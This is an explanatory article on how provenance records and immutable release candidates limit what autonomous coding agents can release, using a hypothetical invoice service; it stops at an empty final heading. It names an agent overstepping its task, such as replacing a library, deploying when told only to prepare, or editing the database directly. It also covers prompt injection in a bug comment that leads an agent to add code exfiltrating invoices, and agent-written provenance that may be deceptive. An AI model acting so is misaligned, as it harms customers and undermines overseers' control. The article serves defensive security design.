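# Provenance records and immutable release candidates as a security control on autonomous coding agents

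## What does it mean for a coding agent to release software?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and uses tools over many steps with little human direction. Releasing software means changing the version its users run. Companies have long automated parts of that work, and by 2026 some let agents take a change most of the way from a bug report to the live service.

Provenance records and immutable release candidates are two ways to limit what a coding agent can release. A provenance record describes how a build system produced a piece of software, including the source and inputs it used. An immutable release candidate is a proposed release that nobody can alter after it has been checked, so any change requires a new candidate. Both predate coding agents and come from software supply-chain security, the field that deals with tampering between the programmer and the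 user.

### From source code to a running service

In a hypothetical example, a company's invoice service rounds the tax on every line of an invoice instead of once on the total, so some customers pay a few cents too much. A developer assigns the bug to a coding agent, which corrects the rounding in the source code, the text from which the program is built. The agent saves the edit as a commit, C1, which is a snapshot of the source with a message, an author's name and a link to the previous snapshot. C1 does not change customers' invoices yet, because it is only text in a repository, the store that holds the project's source and history.

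The agent then opens a pull request, a request to add C1 to the project's main branch, the line of source from which the company builds its releases. A reviewer reads the change, and someone with permission merges it. Some merge settings rewrite a commit and give it a new identifier, but here C1 goes in unchanged. Much of the checking is automatic. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes continuous integration as the process that builds and tests changes automatically before a project accepts them. Kumari reports that GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, ran its own automation service 3.26 billion times in September 2026.

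After the merge, a build platform turns the source into an artefact, the form of the software that servers can run. For the invoice service, the artefact is a container image, D1, which packages the program with the libraries and system files it needs. The company first runs D1 in a test environment, a copy of the live system with made-up invoices. If the totals are correct, the company deploys D1, which means the production servers stop the old image and start the new one. Customers pay the correct tax only after this deployment.

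Four mechanisms let people track what moves along this path. The first is a hash function, which computes a short, fixed-length value from data of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which engineers write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same value, and changing a single byte gives a quite different one. An artefact's hash value is called its digest. Finding a second image with D1's digest by brute force would take about 2^256 attempts. Someone who prepares a harmless image and a harmful one together, hoping to swap them later, would need about 2^128 attempts, which is still far out of reach. The digest can therefore serve as the artefact's name, unlike a label such as "latest", which anyone with the right access can move to another image.

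Git, the program that manages most repositories, hashes commits too, so C1's identifier also fixes its content. But the two hashes don't show that D1 was built from C1. Anyone who did not watch the build has to trust someone else's claim that it was.

To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature over it. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A valid signature does not prove that the message is true or that the rightful owner still had sole control of the key. A credential is a password, token or key that a program presents to show that it may do something, such as write to a repository or deploy to production. The receiving system checks the credential but has little means of knowing who is presenting it.

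### Proposing a change and making it live

An agent can act at any point on the path, whether by writing C1, reviewing or merging a pull request, editing the build instructions, running the tests or calling the deployment tool. Writing C1 proposes a change, and deploying D1 makes it live. The step at which an agent gains the power to release depends on how the company has set up its systems. If every merge into the main branch triggers a deployment, an agent that can merge can release, even if it has never held a production credential.

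Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for companies that use its coding agent Claude Code, separates the power to write code from the power to release it to production. (CI/CD is continuous integration plus the automated delivery that follows it.) The agent submits its code as pull requests, and repository rules prevent it from pushing directly to the main branch. Its jobs run in containers with short-lived tokens and, by default, no production credentials. The agent can deploy to the development environment without approval. Deploying to staging, the last test environment before production, requires an engineer's approval or an already approved merge. For production, the agent prepares the release and a named release manager authorises it through a change ticket. A small program called a hook runs before each release attempt to enforce this rule, and if the hook fails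 to run, the release does not happen.

The agent in this design can change what customers run only by rolling back to the previous version, which it may do because the company has approved that step in advance. There is also a provenance gap. In the lesson's staging example, the agent identifies the version to release by its commit. If a production ticket did the same, the manager would approve commit C1, but the servers would load an image, and the manager would need another reason to believe that the image was D1.

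Organisations probably don't follow the lesson strictly. BlueFlag Security claims that in more than one in five organisations an autonomous agent has already merged code without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities*. BlueFlag sells tools for governing agents, so the figure deserves some caution. It also counts merges, which are releases only where deployment follows automatically.

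### How much code agents write

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), says that commits and pushes (uploads of commits) on GitHub reached new highs in 2026 as developers built with agents. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, about 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the report.

Some large AI developers report that AI writes most of their new code. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, says that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged in May 2026. The shares are lower elsewhere. Developers at more than 500 organisations surveyed by DX estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code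 in the first quarter of 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study of more than 700 software companies by Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who found that agents were behind 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) as of March 2026.

These numbers measure different things. Anthropic counts lines, DX collects developers' own guesses, and GitHub counts pull requests, where a one-line fix counts as much as a rewrite. The most comparable figures are GitHub's 17% and Chen and Stratton's 10.8%, which both cover pull requests in March. GitHub's share more than doubled in the following six months, so figures from early 2026 are probably out of date.

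None of them counts software that an agent released without supervision. Google's figure covers code that humans approved. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review Claude's work, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before the merge, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of other studies, cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. It also summarises a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that autonomous agents raised commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

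Chen and Stratton's results suggest the same thing. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and the average wait between submitting and merging a merge request rose by 49%, while the rate at which companies closed items in their task trackers did not change significantly. The researchers measured closed tasks, not the releases mentioned in the UA.News headline.

Reviewers do not seem to hold back agents' work in particular. @IT reports that in September 2026, developers merged 90% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. In February, the share for pull requests with agent involvement was 83%, which was lower than for the rest. These percentages don't show whether quick merges result from good code or hasty review.

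### Fixing the object, then checking the evidence

The control freezes what the agent proposes as one artefact with one digest, and admits it to production only if trustworthy evidence applies to exactly that artefact.

For the invoice service, the evidence would be signed statements that the company's build platform made D1 from C1, that an authorised reviewer approved C1, and that D1 passed the tests. Signed statements about an artefact are called attestations, and each of these names D1 by its digest or C1 by its identifier. A deployment check compares them with the company's rules before D1 may run. If the agent makes one more small improvement after the tests, the result is a new commit and a new image, D2, and the test results for D1 are not evidence about D2.

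The control establishes that the right reviewers and tests evaluated the code, and that they evaluated the exact bytes being released. The quality of the code still depends on those reviewers and tests, so a company with careless reviewers and thin tests will release bad code even if each release is well documented. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), which measured what happened to projects after they adopted agents, lists quality safeguards and provenance tracking as separate needs.

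### Four ways an agent's release can be wrong

The agent may simply make a mistake. Suppose C1 corrects the rounding on ordinary invoices but breaks it on credit notes, which the tests do not cover. Every statement in the record about D1 is still true, so the check admits it. The record would show a skipped test or a missing review, but not a fault that everyone overlooked. It helps afterwards, when the company wants to know which commit introduced the fault and which image to go back to.

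How often agents make such mistakes varies by product. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often projects reverted, or undid, changes from 37,623 pull requests dated December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reverted 11.5% of changes by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. Reverts are a rough measure of mistakes, because projects also undo sound changes and keep some bad ones, and the agents in use in late 2026 differ from those studied. Still, knowing only that an agent wrote a change seems to be a poor guide to its quality.

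Text that the agent reads while working can also lead to a bad release. An attacker can plant instructions in a bug report, a web page or a library's documentation, which is called prompt injection, and language models do not reliably distinguish such instructions from those of their users. Suppose a comment under the rounding bug leads the agent to add a line that copies every invoice to an outside address. If the line is in C1 and the reviewer misses it, the provenance of D1 is again accurate in every field, because the approved source contains the malicious line. A build record does not normally cover what the agent read before it wrote the code. The record could expose the attack if the planted text had made the agent depart from the approved release process, for instance by building from another repository, because the recorded source would then break the company's rules.

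How well a provenance check protects against a stolen credential depends on which credential was stolen. A thief with only the deployment credential might build a malicious image on a laptop and try to start it in production. The check would reject the image because the company's build platform never signed a record for its digest. A thief with the agent's repository token can submit commits that appear to come from the agent, and the build record will accurately trace the image to those commits. A thief with the key that signs provenance can forge a record whose signature verifies. Shared accounts make a theft harder to investigate, because the logs show one name for the developer, the agent and the thief. BlueFlag reports, in figures published by Help Net Security, that where agents work under a developer's identity, most of those identities hold administrator permissions and nobody monitors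 them. Anthropic has each unattended run act under the agent's own identity, which at least separates the agent's actions from the developer's.

Finally, the agent may exceed its task with no attacker involved and no bug in the code. For example, a developer asks for a rounding fix, and the agent also replaces the payment library, or releases D1 when it was only supposed to prepare it. The deployment check can stop a release that lacks the required approval, but the library change is harder to catch. C1 preserves the change, but build provenance connects D1 to its source, not to the developer's request, so somebody has to compare the commit with the request. If the agent has production access and edits the invoice database directly, it creates no new artefact, so the check has no digest to examine.

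## What does a provenance record say, and who can vouch for it?

A provenance record links C1 to D1, which their hashes cannot do, because it names both the image and the commit the platform built it from. A common format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for grading how well a company protects its builds and source history. SLSA describes the latest version, 1.2, released in November 2025, as backwards compatible with version 1.1.

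### The record for image D1

Below is a shortened record for the invoice service. C1, D1 and B1 stand for full hash values, and plain names replace the web addresses that a real record uses to identify formats, repositories and builders.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "invoice-service", "digest": { "sha256": "D1" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
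  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "company container build v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "company/invoice-service",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "buildFile": "build/release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "source", "digest": { "gitCommit": "C1" } },
        { "name": "base image", "digest": { "sha256": "B1" } }
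      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "company build platform, hosted" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-4812",
        "startedOn": "2026-10-05T09:14:02Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-10-05T09:19:47Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` holds D1's digest. A verifier, usually a program, hashes the image it is checking and compares the result with this digest. The record applies to the image if the two match and is irrelevant if they differ, even when the name "invoice-service" is right. The `predicateType` identifies the set of fields to expect in the rest of the record.

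The `buildType` identifies a template for the build, which defines what the parameters mean. For the invoice service, the template might specify that the platform fetches the repository, follows the build file and packages the output as a container image. Without the `buildType`, a verifier could not know whether `ref` selects the source to build or, for example, the branch where a report is published.

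The `externalParameters` field contains the values that someone outside the platform chose when starting the build. SLSA therefore treats them as untrusted, so the verifier must compare them with what the company expects. It should also reject any parameter it does not recognise, since an unfamiliar one may change the build in a way nobody has considered. In this case the verifier can conclude that the build started from the main branch of the company's own repository and not from a copy the agent had made.

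These parameters name a branch, which moves with every merge, so they do not identify C1. The commit appears under `resolvedDependencies`, the list of artefacts that the build used. The platform looked up the main branch at the start of the run and found C1 there. The list also includes B1, the base image, which contains the system files that D1 needs. SLSA requires only a best effort to make this list complete, so the verifier can conclude that the build used C1 and B1, but not that it used nothing else. If the build file also downloaded fonts, the list might omit them.

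The builder's `id` names the build platform, which in SLSA covers everything a verifier must trust for the record to be accurate, including the hardware and the people who run the service. The `id` proves little by itself, because anyone can write a respected platform's name in a record. SLSA therefore requires verifiers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, GitHub can sign for its own build service, GitHub Actions, but not for Google's.

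The optional run number and times under `metadata` help an investigator find the platform's logs. The example leaves out two other optional fields: `internalParameters`, for values the platform set itself, and `byproducts`, for things such as logs.

The standard format has no field for the agent, the reviewer or the bug report. A platform may add its own fields, but a verifier will ignore any it does not recognise. SLSA covers source history separately, in its Source Track.

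### From a text file to a signed attestation

The outer fields of the record come from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain. Its *Statement layer specification* describes a statement as a subject, a predicate and two fields that identify their formats. The predicate contains the claim. SLSA defines the predicate for builds, and in-toto maintains others for common uses. The company could issue another statement with D1 as its subject and the test results as its predicate, and a verifier could find both statements by the same digest.

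So far the statement is a text file that anyone could edit. It becomes an attestation when a signer puts it in a signed envelope, usually in the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, documentation from a company that sells storage for artefacts, shows that the envelope contains a payload, the payload's type and a list of signatures. The payload is the statement encoded in base64, which turns any bytes into ordinary characters that anyone can decode. The signature covers both the payload and its type, so verification would fail if somebody later replaced C1 with another commit.

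### Signing without a stored key

A company that signs with the same private key for years has to keep the key where the build platform can use it but nobody can copy it. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free signing services, replaces this key with one that exists for a single signature. Sigstore's *Overview* describes a process that would sign D1's record as follows.

1. The signing program creates a private key and a public key in memory.
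2. The build platform gives the program an identity token, a short signed message that names the running job: the release workflow of the invoice repository, on the main branch. This is a workload identity, because it belongs to a job and not to a person.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to that job. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
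4. The program signs the record and discards the private key.
5. The program sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of what it signed to Rekor, a public log designed so that anyone can detect a changed or deleted entry.

To verify the record, a program checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, and checks the proof that Rekor contains the entry. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one the company expects. For a build on GitHub Actions, Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* gives the expected identity as the address of a particular workflow file and a branch or tag, and the expected token issuer as GitHub's token service. Checking only the token issuer is not enough, because any GitHub user can get a certificate with the same token issuer by running a workflow.

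By the time the company deploys D1, the certificate will probably have expired. The verifier only needs evidence that the signing happened within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, which a trusted timestamp can provide. Rekor's first version took the time from its own clock, and Sigstore's *Timestamps* states that this value could change without detection. With version 2, a separate timestamp authority signs the time.

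Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025), which announced the new version that October, says that the new log does not store attestations. The older log still runs alongside it, and Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* still describes Rekor as able to store them. A company that relies on the FAQ could end up with proof that somebody signed a record for D1 but without the record itself. It should keep the record with the image and upgrade its verification software before signing with the new log.

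The log helps a company detect misuse after it happens. If an attacker obtains the release job's identity token, Fulcio will issue a certificate and the forged record will verify. The company can then find a signing event that matches none of its builds, but only if someone checks the log, and Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for watching for certificates in their own name. Purdue University monitors the log to check that nobody has rewritten old entries, but it cannot tell which releases of the invoice service are genuine.

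### What each Build Level asks of the platform

A Sigstore certificate identifies the job that signed the record. Whether a coding agent could have interfered with that job depends on the build platform, and SLSA's Build Levels grade platforms by how well they prevent such interference. In SLSA's terms, the control plane is the part of the platform that starts builds and produces provenance, and the tenant is an untrusted user who defines the build steps. An agent that writes the build file or starts a build is in the tenant's position.

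| Level | What the build platform must do | What it takes to forge a record |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Generate provenance that identifies the output by digest; it need not sign it | Editing a text file |
| Build Level 2 | Run builds on hosted infrastructure, and generate and sign the provenance itself | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build Level 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Exploiting a weakness that is beyond most attackers |

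Level 1 records are meant to catch mistakes, such as building a release from a commit that was never in the official repository, but SLSA's *Build*, a short guide to the levels, calls them "trivial to bypass or forge".

SLSA Level 2 requires the platform to have some control that stops tenants from tampering with provenance, but sets no minimum strength for it. A Level 2 platform may also let the build steps fill in the list of resolved dependencies. For the invoice service, C1 appears only in that list, so the agent's own build file could supply the line that connects D1 to C1.

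Level 3 requires the control plane to generate or verify every field, with some exceptions carried over from Level 2. SLSA advises platforms to document which fields come from the tenant, and a company that relies on the commit in the record should check whether it is one of them. The platform must also list all external parameters and start every build in a fresh environment. Without a fresh environment, an agent could run an experimental build on Monday and leave behind a modified compiler that alters the release build on Tuesday. Level 3 also blocks this kind of tampering through build caches, which store intermediate results for later builds.

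Sigstore's short-lived keys are not enough to make a platform Level 3, because if the signing program runs in the same job as the build steps, a modified step can request the identity token and sign a false record. Attested Delivery's *Promotion Attestation Pipeline Specification* (2026), a draft design document, rates GitHub's own attestation tool at Level 2 by default. The draft says that to reach Level 3, a company must generate provenance in a separate workflow that the developer cannot influence. It gives this only medium confidence and recommends checking GitHub's guidance.

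Even at Level 3, the company has to trust the platform's operator, because a malicious administrator could still forge a record. SLSA's *build env track basics*, part of a track still in development, proposes to reduce the need for this trust by also recording how the operator made and deployed the system image on which the build runs. The levels apply to one build at a time, so D1 can have a Level 3 record while the base image B1 has none.

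### When the agent writes the record itself

Suppose the agent builds D1, writes its own provenance record and gets every field right. The company could not tell that the record was correct, because it would receive the same record if the agent had built D1 without committing its last edit, or if planted text had led it to add a line that copies invoices elsewhere. A record is evidence only if different facts would probably have produced a different record. The agent's record depends on its own account of what happened, which could be mistaken or deceptive, so the record is only a claim, even if the agent signs it with its own key.

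A control plane that fetches the source itself can record which commit it fetched. The agent can influence what the build does, but it would have to defeat the platform's protections to make the record name a different commit from the one the build started from. The record is stronger evidence of the source commit when those protections are harder to defeat.

The format of a record does not affect how far it can be trusted. Patchwork, a small tool for auditing AI coding sessions, writes an in-toto statement after each commit and saves it in a DSSE envelope in the user's home directory. This may well help a developer reconstruct what an agent did. But an agent that runs under the user's account might be able to change the tool or its files, in which case the statement is no more reliable than the agent. Some useful information, such as the agent's reason for a change, can only be a claim.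 A company can keep it as long as the deployment check does not rely on it.

### When the agent controls part of the build

An agent that is allowed to start builds may choose the build parameters. It might select a branch called `fix-rounding` instead of the main branch, or switch on an option that leaves out a security component. The record is still evidence, because the control plane writes down the agent's choices and the verifier can reject an image built with the wrong ones. At Level 2 the record might omit an unusual parameter, but Level 3 requires it to include all of them. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose attacker published a version that did not come from the source it claimed. A build platform that met SLSA's requirements would have recorded the real source.

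A verifier can check the build parameters only if the company can predict what they should be. If the agent passes the platform a list of commands, the list may differ every time, and the verifier has nothing to compare it with. SLSA recommends putting the commands in a file in the repository, so that the parameter is only the file's location, which stays the same from one build to the next.

The agent may then edit that file. Suppose C1 contains the rounding fix and also a change to `build/release.yml` that downloads a finished program from elsewhere and puts it in the image. The platform follows the file, and the record correctly lists C1 as the source of D1 but may omit the download. So the record establishes that a build from C1 produced D1, but not that the program in D1 was built from the source the reviewer read.

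At every level, SLSA allows the build steps to supply the digest of their own output. This gives an attacker little extra power, because a build step could always download a finished image and output it unchanged.

The company is protected here by controlling the build file. Either reviewers have to read changes to it as carefully as changes to the tax calculation, or the company can keep it in a repository the agent cannot write to. A verifier can check the second arrangement from the signing certificate, which has a field for the build instructions responsible for the signature, as Debian's *oid-info.md* explains. An attacker who gets into the build by another route can still produce malicious releases with valid provenance, as happened in the compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

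An agent might also build D1 on its own machine and upload the result. SLSA's definition of a build platform covers an individual's workstation, so the agent's record could meet Level 1, but not Level 2, which requires hosted infrastructure. If the agent named the company's platform in the builder field, the check would still fail because the agent cannot sign as that platform.

Self-hosted runners, which are machines that a customer connects to a hosted build service to carry out the build steps, blur this distinction. If the agent controls such a machine, it can replace the program during the build, and the hosted service may then sign a record that looks accurate. SLSA sets security requirements for any system that supplies information for the record, but none for a runner that only performs individual tasks while the service writes the record by itself. A company that lets agents administer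 runners should therefore probably exclude those machines from release builds. SLSA suggests that each self-hosted runner might have its own builder identity, which would let a verifier reject it. GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* describes a setup in which the signing certificate also includes the runner's type.

### Signatures, ingredient lists and audit logs

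Companies often hold other records about a release, and some of them look similar to provenance.

A signature on D1 does not by itself show where the image came from. The signer might have built it from C1 or downloaded it. Sigstore provides more evidence, because the certificate for a build job can include the repository and commit for which the job ran. But the certificate describes only the job that signed the image, and a job running for C1 can sign an image that came from somewhere else. The company therefore also needs a record of the build.

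A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside an artefact, typically with their versions and licences. If researchers find a flaw in a library that writes PDF files, the company can search its SBOMs and learn that D1 contains the faulty version. D1's provenance might not help, because its list of resolved dependencies can be incomplete and need not give version numbers. An SBOM, however, does not normally show which commit the image was built from or which platform built it. The two records can support each other. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and its own requirements to the hygiene and sealing rules that make the label believable. Provenance can also describe how a tool produced the SBOM.

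An audit log records events in order, such as the agent opening a pull request, an engineer merging it and the release job starting. It can include events that produce no artefact, like a failed login or a direct edit to the invoice database. A provenance record describes one build and its outputs, so deploying D1 doesn't change its record. To find out why run 4812 started, an investigator would take the run number from D1's provenance and look it up in the platform's log. Rekor is also a log, but it covers only signing events. It would show when someone signed D1's record and under which identity, but not what the agent did before or after.

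## What makes a release candidate immutable, and what can still change around it?

The signed record for the invoice service identifies D1 by digest, but deployment tools often use a tag, which is a label that can be moved to a different image. A tool might pull `invoice-service:1.8` from the registry, the store that holds the company's images, where 1.8 is the tag. Git tags and branches can likewise be moved to different commits. The company therefore has an immutable candidate only if every step from the tests to the production servers uses the digest.

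A container image consists of layers, which are archives of files, and a configuration file with details such as the start command. A file called the manifest lists the digest, or hash, of each part, and the image's digest is the hash of the manifest. If someone changes one byte of the tax calculation, the layer that contains it gets a new digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the image's digest. A server that pulls the image by its digest, D1, can hash what it receives and reject anything that doesn't match, while a server that pulls tag 1.8 has to accept whatever the registry currently has under that tag.

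### The tag attack of March 2025

In March 2025 attackers used movable tags to steal passwords and keys from software projects. They targeted tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that detects which files a pull request changes. An Action is a reusable step that a project calls from its build file, often by a version tag. The attackers made many existing tags point to one malicious commit, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory in a public vulnerability database. More than 23,000 repositories used the Action. When an affected project ran a build, the malicious code searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, where anyone could read them if the log was public.

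Staying on an old version gave no protection because the attackers had changed tags v1 through v45.0.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025). They may have got in through another compromised Action, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

If the invoice service's build file had called this Action by tag, its builds would have started running the attackers' code without any change to C1. Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised*, a security company's guide to the attack, advises projects to refer to Actions by commit hash. A project that had already pinned the Action to a safe commit would have kept running that commit. The repair also relied on moving tags. According to the advisory, projects that use tags such as v35 don't need to change their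 build files, because those tags now point to safe code.

### Locking a tag

GitHub has since added a way to lock tags on releases. A release on GitHub is a published version of a project, with a tag and files to download. GitHub's *Immutable releases* explains that once a project publishes an immutable release, nobody can move its tag to another commit or alter its files. Nobody can reuse the tag's name either, even after deleting the release or replacing the repository with a new one of the same name. GitHub also produces an attestation that lists the tag, the commit and the files, so users can check their copies.

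GitHub made immutable releases available to everyone in October 2025 (*Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025). A project or organisation has to switch the feature on. Older releases stay changeable unless the project republishes them, according to GitHub's *Releases now support immutability in public preview* (2025). Some container registries have a similar setting. Amazon's, for example, can reject an upload that reuses an existing tag.

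A locked tag is easier to read than a digest's 64 hexadecimal characters, but people have to trust the host to enforce the lock. The invoice company can use both by having its release tool look up the tag once, before the tests, and use the digest from then on.

### Testing one build and releasing another

Suppose the company's release job builds from the main branch instead of deploying a stored image.

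1. At 10:00 the build platform makes D1 from C1, and D1 passes the tests.
2. At 10:10 the release manager approves the rounding fix.
3. At 10:12 the agent merges C2, which tidies up a function it noticed while fixing the bug.
4. At 10:15 the release job fetches the main branch, finds C2, builds D2 and deploys it.

Customers now use an image that nobody has tested or approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the thing they checked changed before they used it. It can happen even if the agent intends no harm. It can also happen without a second build if the job deploys an image by tag and the tag has moved from D1 to D2.

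*Forge Deploy*, SmolForge's guide to a hosting service in limited trial, describes a safeguard in which Forge checks, before an automatic release, that the candidate's commit is still the newest on the chosen branch and still passes the required checks. In this example, Forge would block the release of C1 after 10:12, and C2 would need its own candidate and tests.

A more careful release job might fetch C1 by its identifier and build that, but it would probably still not get D1. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories containing a Dockerfile, which is a list of instructions for building a container image. Solarin could build images from 1,123 of them, and built each twice with the same tools. Only 30 gave the same digest both times. Another 209 matched after Solarin standardised the timestamps, but 884 still differed. Among the pairs Solarin inspected,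 43% differed in their system logs and 20% in compiled code.

Many of these differences are probably harmless. But a new timestamp and a malicious line of code both change the digest, so the company can't use the digest to tell them apart.

Over longer periods, rebuilding an image can also change the software inside it. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds less than two years after they had succeeded on GitHub in 2023. Only 3,836 still worked. The researchers could compare installed packages with the original for 1,096 images, and only 70 had all the same versions. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

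None of the rebuilt images had its original digest, and only four had files with the same contents as the originals. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (Gavrilov and Ylli, 2026) overstates this result by reporting that 4 of 1,096 images were identical byte for byte. A deployment check that compared digests would have treated all four as new images.

A company that rebuilds C1 an hour after the tests should see far fewer changed packages than Malka and colleagues did after two years. Solarin's test is the closer comparison because the builds were done soon after one another, and nearly all the digests still differed. Some projects do achieve reproducible builds, which also let outsiders check the build platform. But the invoice company can release what it tested without them, by keeping D1 and deploying it.

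### Building once and promoting the result

Promotion means moving the same built artefact from test to production without rebuilding it. Gavrilov and Ylli compare it with building on the production servers, where each server fetches the source, downloads the libraries and compiles its own copy. If three out of ten servers fail to reach a download site, the service runs two versions at once, and no single build log shows the split. An attacker who controls the repository can also reach production at the next deployment, because the servers take their code directly from the repository.

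With promotion, the company builds once and every server receives the same artefact. A change to the repository can reach customers only through a new build and release. But the build machine and the artefact store become more attractive targets, because anyone who controls either can affect every server. Gavrilov and Ylli recommend defending both as if they were part of production.

To deploy Gavrilov and Ylli's web application on Amazon's cloud, a release engineer builds a 10 MB zip file on a workstation and uploads it to a storage area. The upload starts a script that publishes the web pages and then has Amazon's platform install the program on two servers, one after the other. To promote the release to production, the engineer uploads the same zip file to the production storage area. The file can be identical in both environments because the servers fetch their own passwords and settings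 during installation.

The team released 22 versions in the first 29 days after production began using the system. Gavrilov and Ylli, who built and operate the system, timed 31 production rollouts between 28 July and 3 September 2026. The median rollout took 398 seconds, and none took more than 411. Installing the program on the first server took about 36 seconds, and health checks accounted for most of the remaining time. The figures don't show whether promotion is faster than building on the servers, because the team never timed building on the servers.

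The system promotes the file with almost no checks. The build records a hash, but nothing compares it with the file before installation. The file has no signature or provenance, and nobody scans it for known vulnerabilities. The team approves releases in a discussion forum, but the release script does not check for that approval. Nothing confirms that the file in production is the one that ran in the acceptance environment, and the release system does not record who uploaded the file.

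As a result, anyone who can write to the production storage area can release any code. If the invoice company used this design and let its agent store finished builds there, the agent could also release code, perhaps without the company realising it. Gavrilov and Ylli say that adding each missing check would take one more step. Without the checks, promotion gives a company consistent copies and a simple way to return to an earlier release, but little assurance about where the copies came from.

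The automatic rollout also failed to update a background program on a separate server, which kept running the old code until someone restarted it. The program applied the previous release's rules to new work without showing an error. On 19 August the team extended its release command to restart this program and apply database changes.

Three times, someone uploaded a new file during a rollout, and the script published the newer web pages before Amazon's platform rejected the update. Customers then had new pages with older server code until the next successful run.

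### What a candidate must fix besides the code

A candidate should therefore cover everything that has to match when the release goes live. Forge, which runs applications on servers owned by the hosting company Cloudflare, has one of the more complete published designs. It ties each candidate to a commit and hashes the compiled program together with other details of the release. The table applies the main details to the invoice service.

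| What the candidate fixes | What could go wrong if it were free to change |
|---|---|
| Exact commit | The branch moves to C2 after the tests on C1 |
| Configuration | The tested program starts with untested settings |
| Assets, such as web pages and images | New invoice pages call server code that is still old |
| Deployment target | A candidate meant for one service replaces another |
| Production version at the time of the build | An older candidate overwrites a more recent fix |
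| Resource bindings | The program writes invoices to the wrong database |

A resource binding connects a name in the program, such as `INVOICES`, to a database or other resource. If someone changes the binding, the same code can read and write different data.

A candidate records the production version because another release may happen while the candidate is waiting. Suppose production runs D0 when the platform prepares D1. Before the manager releases D1, an engineer deploys another image that fixes a crash. D1 lacks that fix, so releasing it would bring the crash back. Forge checks the live version immediately before the switch and stops the release if that version differs from the one recorded in the candidate. The company would then prepare a new candidate that includes both the crash fix and D1's changes. Programmers call this kind of check compare-and-swap, which means replacing a value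 only if it still matches the value last read.

Test and production usually need different settings, which makes it harder to release exactly what the company tested. SmolForge addresses this by separating releases from deployments. A release contains the source and the built artefacts and is the same in every environment. A deployment applies that release to one environment under a fixed plan, and if the environment's policy changes, Forge makes a new plan without rebuilding the software. The invoice company could similarly record one digest for D1 and another for its production settings, and ask the manager to approve the pair.

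All this comes from SmolForge's own documents, so it is better evidence of what a candidate should include than of how reliably Forge enforces it. According to the same documents, trying out a frozen candidate can be risky because a Forge preview of an existing Cloudflare application can use the live application's databases and secrets. The project has to accept this explicitly in its configuration. An agent that tested D1 in such a preview could alter real invoices.

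### Linking the test results to the candidate

The company also has to know that its test results belong to D1. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that controls when a coding agent's work may move to the next stage. The system keeps a separate digest for each evidence file, for the artefact and for the formal report. Its artefact is a set of code changes, but the distinction also applies to a container image.

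For the invoice service, the evidence might be a test log, the artefact would be D1, and the report might be a short file stating that all tests passed. If the company checked only the report's digest, it would know that the report had not changed, but the report could still be about D2. The report therefore needs to include the digests of both D1 and the log. LoopSkill accepts a result only when the report, the artefact and the task the agent received all match.

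Agents struggled to satisfy the strict matching. In an experiment that allowed 30 minutes per task, none of the 19 scored LoopSkill runs completed the whole procedure, although seven produced a correct fix. Eight runs failed because of problems with the artefact or the report, such as a reference to the wrong digest. An ordinary coding agent without these controls solved 14 of 20 tasks. Zhao and colleagues cut the experiment short after seeing some of the results, so they describe the comparison as exploratory. They suggest that ordinary software should calculate the digests and fill them in, since language models make mistakes when copying such values from one form to another.

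### What can change while the digest stays the same

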